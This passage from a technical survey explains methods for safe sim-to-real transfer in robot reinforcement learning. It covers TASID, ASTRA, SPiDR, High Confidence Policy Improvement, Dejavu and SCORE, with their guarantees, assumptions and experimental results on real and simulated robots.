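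The comparison is somewhat unfair to TASID. A model that recognises movements can use the same few rules in every corridor, but this decoder has to identify a place from a single image. A larger building has more places to identify, so ln|Φ| will probably grow with the number of states, S, even though S doesn't appear in the formula.

The result is interesting for safety because it also limits how often the robot misreads its position during training. The expected total is at most about H ln|Φ|, or 2.7 million in this example, however many episodes the robot runs. With an exact model, the robot can also follow its planned policy throughout without ever having to choose an action at random, but it may still drive down the stairs after misreading its position.

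Amortila and colleagues also give a method that works without revealed states, by learning a decoder and a model of the movements together. Joint learning alone can produce a useless decoder. In a combination lock, for instance, a decoder that assigns every image to one state makes perfect predictions until the agent opens the lock. The method prevents this by favouring models that predict high rewards. With a typical learning algorithm, the bound grows with 1/ε¹⁴ and with another coverage measure, which on an ordinary floor can be as large as the number of states.

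### Images that leave the position uncertain

All these results assume that each image can come from only one latent state. With a full simulator, engineers often train an expert policy that receives the true state, then train a second policy to copy the expert from images alone. *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2024) proves that this can fail when the agent cannot work out the state. For example, an expert that knows which of two doors is unlocked never stops to read the notice between them, so its copy does not learn to read it either.

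The paper shows that copying works under a "deterministic filter" condition, which requires the previous state, the action and the new observation to determine the new state exactly. Every block MDP satisfies this condition, and so do some environments where different states can produce the same image. For example, a building with two identical corridors can satisfy it if the robot's previous position and action determine which corridor it has entered. TASID also infers each position from the previous one, so a similar condition might allow a proof for buildings with places that look alike.

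*To Distill or Decide?* (2025) examines the case where images identify the state only approximately. In its experiments with simulated walking robots, the randomness of the underlying movements mainly determined whether copying an expert worked better than learning directly from observations. Training the expert with more motor noise than in the target environment could also improve the copy. TASID likewise plans for more harmful slips than the robot is likely to encounter.

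The copying happens in simulation, so having more states adds computation but doesn't in itself add real trials. The method does need simulated images, which a floor plan cannot provide.

### A simulator that leaves out part of the state

In the floor-plan problem, the robot doesn't know its position, but its position and heading would be enough to predict its next move. *Abstract Sim2Real through Approximate Information States* (Deng, Li and Hanna, 2026) studies a robot that knows its position but whose simulator omits other things that affect its movements.

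One example is the NAO, a small two-legged robot. The simulator treats it as a moving point, described by two coordinates and two velocities. The real state has 30 dimensions, including the positions of the joints. After a sudden change of direction, the robot may be unsteady. A steady and an unsteady robot can have the same position and velocity, and so the same state in the simulator, but they need different actions. A policy that receives only the simulator's four numbers is therefore in a partially observable environment, even if the robot's sensors work perfectly.

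This also makes the simulator hard to correct. An engineer could record the average result of each action at each position and velocity, but that average would combine results from steady and unsteady robots and might describe neither. It would also change whenever a new policy made the robot turn more or less often. The correction has to depend on earlier states and actions, because a robot that has just made several sharp turns is more likely to be unsteady. A series of failed moves would likewise soon reveal a jammed wheel, which TASID's model of errors excludes.

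Deng and colleagues call their method ASTRA. It has five steps:

1. The robot makes a number of real runs and records its states, actions and rewards. A known function converts each real state into the simulator's simpler version.
2. For every recorded move, the engineer puts the simulator into the corresponding state and runs the same action there. This shows how far the simulator's prediction is from the real result.
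3. A recurrent neural network learns to compress the history into a short summary. From this summary, it has to correct the simulator's prediction, predict the real reward and predict the next summary.
4. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy in the corrected simulator, with the summary as its input.
5. A second network learns to produce matching summaries from the real robot's own history, so that the policy can run on the robot.

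Deng and colleagues tested the method on a real NAO robot in two tasks. In the first, the robot had to walk through a maze without hitting a wall. In the second, it had to kick a ball into a goal within 30 seconds. The table gives average success rates over three training runs per method, with 20 trials per run.

| Method | Maze | Ball-kicking |
|---|---|---|
| Learning only from the recorded real data | 17% | 5% |
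| Direct transfer | 27% | 7% |
| Domain randomization | 33% | 12% |
| COMPASS, a stronger form of domain randomization | 50% | 40% |
| NAS, a history-based correction trained only to predict the next state | 53% | 37% |
| ASTRA | 73% | 56% |

ASTRA's lead in the maze is fairly clear, because its results and those of NAS varied little between training runs. In the ball-kicking task, the standard deviation was 25 percentage points for COMPASS and 22 for NAS, so three runs are too few to be confident that ASTRA is better than either.

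In a simulated maze with a four-legged robot, ASTRA succeeded in 40 per cent of trials. The success rate fell to 29 per cent without the reward prediction and to 35 per cent without the prediction of the next summary. The summary therefore seems to work better when it must also contain information relevant to the task.

The method needed few real runs. For the maze, the researchers recorded 50 runs and rotated and shifted them to make 200. For ball-kicking, they recorded 200. In the simulated maze, most of the improvement came between 50 and 150 runs, and going from 150 to 300 raised the success rate by less than 10 per cent.

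Deng and colleagues report experimental results and do not prove a bound on the number of real trials. They suggest that performance levelled off once the data covered enough of the state space, so a larger environment might need more runs. But rotating and shifting the recordings makes sense only if the robot's errors are much the same everywhere in the maze, which would not be true if one patch of floor were polished stone. If the errors are that uniform, the amount of data should depend more on how the robot walks than on the size of the environment.

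The method also needs the function that converts real states into simulated ones. For a robot with only a camera and a floor plan, that function is the decoder TASID has to learn. Deng and colleagues add that even the history may not be enough if the simulator leaves out too much.

The corrected simulator made the policy more careful. On successful runs through the real maze, ASTRA's robot walked 12.3 metres on average, compared with 10.9 metres for direct transfer, which Deng and colleagues attribute to the robot keeping further from corners. Data collection was less careful, because the recorded runs for ball-kicking and the simulated mazes came from policies that acted at random. Random actions made a simulated humanoid fail immediately, so the researchers had to record a partly trained policy instead.

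## 2015 to 2026: checking that a simulator-trained policy is safe before it acts

Deng and colleagues measured how often their policies failed in the real maze by sending the robot through it. That is acceptable when the worst outcome is a small robot bumping into a wall. If the robot could fall down the stairs or hit somebody, an engineer needs an estimate of the risk before a new policy takes control. The estimate can come from the simulator or from data collected by an older policy.

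### A limit on expected cost

In the grid world with lava, a single reward had to express both how much the task matters and how bad an accident is. A *constrained MDP* separates the two. On every step the environment returns a cost c as well as a reward, and the agent has to

maximise V^π subject to C^π ≤ ℓ, where C^π = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …].

C^π is the policy's expected cost, ℓ is a limit the engineer chooses, and γ is a discount factor just below 1 that gives later costs slightly less weight. A policy is safe in this sense if its expected cost in the target environment is at most ℓ. For example, if a fall has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0, then ℓ = 0.001 permits an average of one fall per thousand episodes, ignoring the discount. A policy with a higher rate is unsafe regardless of how much reward it earns.

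The limit applies to an average, so a robot that falls in its first episode may still be following a safe policy. Over 10,000 episodes, the same limit permits ten falls.

### How a policy that is safe in simulation breaks the limit

*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a small simulator error makes an unsafe action appear safe. A robot chooses between two actions, either of which may take it to a state where every later step brings both a reward and a cost. Otherwise it gets neither. The first action leads to this state with probability 0.55 in every simulator but 0.60 in reality, and the second with probability 0.50 in every simulator but 0.55 in reality. The cost limit corresponds to a probability of 0.55.

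Training selects the first action, because it earns more reward and just meets the limit in simulation. In reality it exceeds the limit, while the second action would have been safe. The simulators are wrong by only five percentage points, and smaller errors can cause the same failure if the limit is adjusted to match. Domain randomization doesn't help, because all the simulators err in the same direction.

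The example works because reward and cost rise together, so training pushes the policy up to the cost limit and leaves no margin for error. A policy can also learn to favour states where the simulator underestimates the cost. By a bound similar to the simulation lemma, the real cost exceeds the simulated cost by at most a constant times the average mismatch between simulator and reality over the states and actions that the policy visits. An engineer who knew the mismatch could leave a large enough margin, but measuring it requires real data.

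### Judging a new policy from an old policy's data

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, used real data but no simulator. Many machines already run under some policy, and its records contain information about policies that nobody has tried. Their algorithm uses these records to propose a new policy. It has at most a probability δ of returning a policy whose expected reward is below a chosen floor, such as the current policy's performance. Safety here means a minimum expected reward, with no separate cost function.

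The method uses *importance weighting*. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to choose the actions in a recorded episode, that episode counts double, and if it would never choose them, the episode has zero weight. The probability of an episode also depends on how the environment responds to each action, but this factor is the same for both policies and cancels, so the calculation needs only the two policies' action probabilities and no model of the environment.

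Thomas and colleagues point out that their method also works in partially observable environments, with observations in place of states. A robot with a camera can therefore calculate the weights without a decoder. The weights depend only on how likely each policy was to choose the recorded action after the recorded images.

The algorithm has three steps:

1. It sets aside a fifth of the recorded episodes for training and keeps the rest for a test.
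2. It searches the training data for the policy that it expects to perform best and to pass the test.
3. It uses the test data to calculate a lower confidence bound on that policy's expected reward. If the bound is at or above the floor, it returns the policy. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

The split matters because a search may compare thousands of policies, and some will look good on the training data by luck. Only one policy is evaluated on the test data, so there is only one chance of a lucky pass.

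On Mountain Car, a standard task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, the strictest version of the test needed 900 recorded episodes to find an improvement, or 400 with a more careful search. Versions that rely on statistical approximations needed as few as 50. The algorithm wrongly declared fewer than 0.6 per cent of policies safe, although it was set to allow 5 per cent. Much of the data was therefore needed only because the test was more cautious than the task required.

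The guarantee weakens if the engineer repeats the procedure. The 2015 paper put the probability of accepting at least one bad policy over k rounds at no more than 2δ. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this bound to kδ. With δ = 0.05, the corrected bound reaches 1 after twenty rounds and no longer guarantees anything.

### Penalising disagreement between simulators

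SPiDR aims to make the first real run of a new policy safe, so it cannot rely on real data from that policy. Instead, it adds a safety margin in simulation and makes the margin larger where the simulators' predictions differ.

Training starts like ordinary domain randomization. At every simulated step, a group of further randomized simulators predicts the next state from the same state and action. The algorithm adds up the variance of these predictions over all the dimensions of the state, which gives a measure of disagreement v(s, a), and replaces the cost with

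c(s, a) + λ · v(s, a).

The weight λ controls how cautious the policy becomes. Any algorithm for constrained MDPs can then train on the new cost. For a legged robot, v is high when the robot stumbles, because small differences in mass or motor strength then determine whether it recovers.

As and colleagues proved that the trained policy respects the limit in reality if the penalty is everywhere at least as large as the effect of the worst mismatch between the simulators and reality. Disagreement between simulators is only a stand-in for that mismatch. To connect the two, the proof assumes that:

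- reality is close to the average of the randomized simulators;
- the possible states lie in a bounded region;
- the simulated next states always show some spread;
- a small change of state changes the expected future cost only a little.

The top of a staircase is a hard case for the last assumption, because one square can separate a harmless position from a fall. The first assumption fails if every simulator shows level floor where there are stairs. The simulators then all make the same prediction, so v is close to zero and the policy receives no penalty for driving over the edge.

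SPiDR had encouraging results in small tests on two real robots. A fast remote-controlled car had to reach a goal past obstacles, with five trials per policy. The Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, had to follow speed commands, with ten trials per policy and a cost whenever a joint came close to the end of its range. SPiDR stayed within the cost limit on both robots, while ordinary domain randomization met the limit in simulation but far exceeded it in reality. SPiDR also earned more reward on the car, because the other policies drove too fast and often overshot the goal.

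The Go1 followed commands in only 12 per cent of trials and fell in the rest when trained with RAMU, another method for robust and safe learning. It completed every trial when trained with SPiDR. The comparison is somewhat unfair because RAMU's training used a single simulator without randomization.

The real car exceeded its cost limit even when the limit in simulation was tightened to zero, partly because the learning algorithm could not find a policy that met such a strict requirement.

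The weight λ is harder to choose in practice than in theory. The recommended procedure is to start with a high value and lower it in steps, testing each policy on the real robot until its cost approaches the limit. The first run is safe if the starting value is high enough, but an engineer has to judge that from experience. Later runs are meant to approach the limit, so finding a policy that is both safe and useful still takes real trials.

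### A test before every deployment

*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, November 2026) combined the two approaches. Its method, Dejavu, trains new policies in a simulator and tests each one on data that the current policy collected in the target environment.

1. The engineer starts with a *baseline policy* that is safe in the target environment.
2. A learning algorithm trains a candidate in the simulator, starting from the baseline and with a penalty for moving far away from it. The candidate then stays fixed.
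3. The baseline keeps running in the target environment and records its observations, actions and costs.
4. Importance weights convert these records into an estimate of the candidate's expected cost.
5. After each batch of episodes, the test calculates an upper confidence bound on that cost. If the bound is at or below ℓ, the candidate becomes the new baseline, and the process starts again with new data.
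6. If the data budget runs out first, or a pass becomes unlikely, the test rejects the candidate. The next candidate can reuse the same data.

The candidate policy does not act in the target environment until it passes the safety check. All the real data come from a policy that would have run anyway, so collecting them adds no risk.

#### One weighted episode

Suppose a move that ends beside the stairs has a cost of 1, and γ = 0.99. The table shows four moves that the robot made under the baseline policy. The ratio is the candidate's probability of choosing the recorded action divided by the baseline's, and the weight is the product of the ratios so far.

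| Move | Baseline's probability | Candidate's probability | Ratio | Weight | Cost | Weighted, discounted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1 | 1.19 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 1.20 | 1 | 1.16 |

The baseline's discounted cost in this episode is 1.96. For the candidate, the episode counts as 2.35, because the candidate is more likely to make the moves that led to the stairs. The average of these reweighted costs over many episodes approaches the candidate's expected cost.

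#### A test that can stop at any time

An ordinary confidence bound is valid only if the number of episodes is fixed in advance. An engineer who recalculates it after every batch and stops at the first good result is more likely to pass an unsafe policy by chance. Dejavu avoids this by betting against the claim that the candidate's expected cost is at or above the limit.

The test starts with a capital of 1. After each episode, it multiplies the capital by

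1 + b(m − Y),

where Y is the episode's weighted cost as a fraction of the largest possible value, m is the cost limit on the same scale, and b is a stake chosen before the episode. Capital grows when the cost is below the limit and shrinks when it is above. If the candidate's true expected cost is at the limit or higher, the bet is fair at best, and a theorem from 1939 states that the capital then ever reaches 1/α with probability at most α. This holds however long the test runs, so the engineer can check after every batch and stop at the first pass.

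For example, let m = 0.2 and b = 0.5. An episode without cost multiplies the capital by 1.1, and one with the largest possible cost multiplies it by 0.6. With Tangri and Calliess's settings, the first test has α = 0.01875, so the capital has to grow about 53-fold. Forty-two consecutive episodes without cost would be enough.

Their actual tasks were much more demanding. In two of the three, an episode lasted 1,000 steps and its weighted cost could in theory reach 272, but the limits were only 5 and 8. Their formula implies that, with the limit of 5, even a candidate that never incurs a cost needs at least 425 episodes on average to pass the first test.

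#### An error budget for all future tests

Dejavu divides a fixed total error probability among all the tests that could ever take place. The tests under the first baseline share half of the total, those under the second a sixth, those under the third a twelfth, and so on, with the fractions adding up to 1. If every test instead had the same error probability, the total would eventually exceed 1, as it does when the algorithm of Thomas and colleagues runs repeatedly.

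Later tests would soon have almost none of the allowed error probability left, so when a candidate passes, its test's share is reused for the next baseline's tests. This doesn't weaken the guarantee. If the candidate was safe, its test made no error and the share is still available. If it was unsafe, the guarantee has already failed, regardless of later errors.

In the experiments, the total error probability allowed across all tests was 0.075, and the probability that the initial policy was unsafe was at most 0.025. The probability that at least one deployed policy exceeds the cost limit is therefore at most 0.1, however many updates follow.

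#### What has to be true

The first requirement is a safe initial policy. If none is known, an engineer can train a cautious policy in the simulator and verify it in a separate set of real episodes. Tangri and Calliess did this, using up to 1,024 episodes for verification. An unsafe policy would have caused harm during those episodes.

The weights must also stay below a known maximum, about 2.7 in the experiments. Dejavu cuts off any larger weight, so it underestimates the candidate's cost. The penalty for moving away from the baseline keeps the weights small, but they multiply over an episode. If the two policies differ by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.001 on each step, the logarithm of the weight has a standard deviation of roughly 0.35 after 60 steps and 1.4 after 1,000. The cut-off is at a logarithm of 1, so the policy can change only very slightly when episodes are long.

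This assumption did not hold in the experiments. On one task, the cut-off removed 20 per cent of the total weight on average. If it removed that share on every step, the theory would allow the test to underestimate the cost by up to 20, four times the limit. The actual errors were probably much smaller, but the formal guarantee does not apply there.

The candidate must also not learn from the current baseline's real data, since it could then fit the test. Episodes must be independent, and the environment must not change, as it would in a building that fills with visitors every summer.

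#### Results, and the effect of a poor simulator

All three experiments were run in software, with a deliberately optimistic simulation for training and a second simulation as the target environment, standing in for reality. In the first, a running robot had to stay below a speed limit. In the second, a robot had to reach a goal without entering hazard zones. The third used a frozen lake of 4 by 4 tiles, where moves succeeded half the time in training but only 30 to 40 per cent of the time in the target environment.

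Over 20 runs per task, Dejavu met its safety guarantee and earned more reward than the other safe methods. The approach of Thomas and colleagues was also safe but hardly improved on the initial policy. SPiDR was safe but earned less reward than Dejavu, and its λ had to be tuned separately for each target environment. An algorithm that learned directly in the target environment earned the most reward but often deployed policies that exceeded the limit.

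Dejavu used 9.6 million, 8.7 million and 0.8 million steps in the target environment. At one step a second, 9.6 million steps would take about 111 days. Tangri and Calliess say the method's main limitation is the amount of data it needs.

The test doesn't use the simulator, so a bad simulator cannot make an unsafe candidate more likely to pass. It can lead to longer tests and more rejections, because the candidate's true cost may be closer to the limit than predicted, or above it. Suppose the limit is 5 and the simulator predicts a cost of 3, but the true cost is 4.5. The distance to the limit is 0.5 instead of 2, so the test needs between four and sixteen times as many episodes. If the true cost is 6, the candidate can pass only through a statistical error, which the budget already covers.

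### Keeping to actions that worked in reality

A third approach uses real data to restrict what the policy can learn in simulation. *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (Yu, Huey and colleagues, 2026) begins with a robot arm that has to reach a light bulb. A barrier blocks the direct route, but the simulator omits it, so ordinary training produces a policy that takes that route and fails on the real arm. The paper also constructs a small MDP in which the shortest route in simulation passes through a state from which the real robot cannot recover.

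As with a floor plan that omits the stairs, more training in the simulator only makes the policy better at taking the shortcut.

Their method, SCORE, starts with a *base policy* that imitates human demonstrations on the real robot. This policy maps an observation and a random vector to an action, so different vectors produce different actions that the demonstrators might have taken. Yu and colleagues freeze the base policy and use reinforcement learning in simulation to train a second, small policy that chooses the vector. It can select the fastest or most precise of the demonstrated behaviours but cannot produce a new one. In the full version, it may also add a small correction to the action.

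They call this a *support constraint*. The usual alternative keeps the new policy close to the base policy on average, which also preserves the base policy's slow and clumsy behavior.

SCORE was tested on eight real tasks with a robot hand, such as pinching a cube, screwing in a bulb and picking up a credit card. Each task had 8 to 24 trials, and the table shows average success rates.

| Method | In simulation | On the real robot |
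|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 2% | 38% |
| FPO, which has no constraint | 62% | 18% |
| RialTo, which stays close to demonstrations | 62% | 27% |
| Residual-RL, which makes small corrections only | 68% | 60% |
| SCORE without corrections | 76% | 79% |
| SCORE | 76% | 90% |

Some methods did better in reality than in simulation because the simulated tasks were harder. But FPO improved greatly in simulation and left the real robot performing worse than before training. In one task it learned to strike the table hard with the hand, and in another it twisted the bulb so hard that the stand came off the table.

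SCORE's guarantee covers reward but not safety cost. If the simulator ranks feasible policies in the right order, and recombining demonstrated actions never leads anywhere infeasible, the resulting policy earns at least as much reward in reality as the best policy that the base policy's actions allow. But "feasible" only means that the real robot can get there, so a fall down the stairs counts as feasible. If a demonstrator once drove too close to the edge of the stairs, that action remains available, and training in a simulator without stairs could make the policy choose it more often.

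### What each method promises

| Method | What it guarantees | For which policies, and when | Real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas and colleagues | Expected reward above a floor | Each returned policy, one test at a time | Records of older policies |
| SPiDR | Expected cost within the limit, if the penalty covers the mismatch | Any policy that meets the stricter limit, from its first run | None in theory, some trials to set λ |
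| Dejavu | Expected cost within the limit | All policies ever deployed, with one total error probability | Records of the current safe policy |
| SCORE | The best reward that demonstrated actions allow, with no cost limit | The final policy, if the simulator ranks policies correctly | 90 to 170 demonstrations per task |

None of these methods has a real-data requirement that explicitly depends on the number of states. SPiDR's theory includes that number only for simulated samples. Dejavu's data requirement depends on episode length, the difference between the two policies and the distance to the cost limit. SCORE has no such bound, and its demonstrations have to cover the space in which the robot works. When all the demonstrations came from the right side of a table, it did badly on the left. Adding ten clumsy, unsuccessful attempts on the left raised its success rate from 30 to 64 per cent.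 SCORE would probably need more demonstrations for a larger building.

Rare accidents are a bigger problem for Dejavu than large buildings are. Suppose the robot with the floor plan is allowed to fall in at most one episode in 10,000. A candidate policy that never falls needs about 216,000 recorded episodes to pass the first test, even if the calculation takes into account that the robot can fall only once per episode. At one minute per episode, recording them takes 150 days.

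A policy from TASID would be hard to test this way because it chooses each action with certainty. If the baseline chooses the same action 99 per cent of the time, an episode of 60 matching moves has a weight of 1.8, which is below the cut-off. At 90 per cent, the weight is about 556. The test would therefore work only if the robot already followed almost the same policy.

TASID's random actions during training are a separate risk, because they can cause accidents before there is a finished policy to check. An engineer could test the data-collecting policy too, since it also has an expected cost. But that test would need records from an earlier policy that took the same actions in the same places and still qualified as safe. For example, a policy that never lets the robot leave the lift is a safe baseline, but its records contain no evidence about driving.
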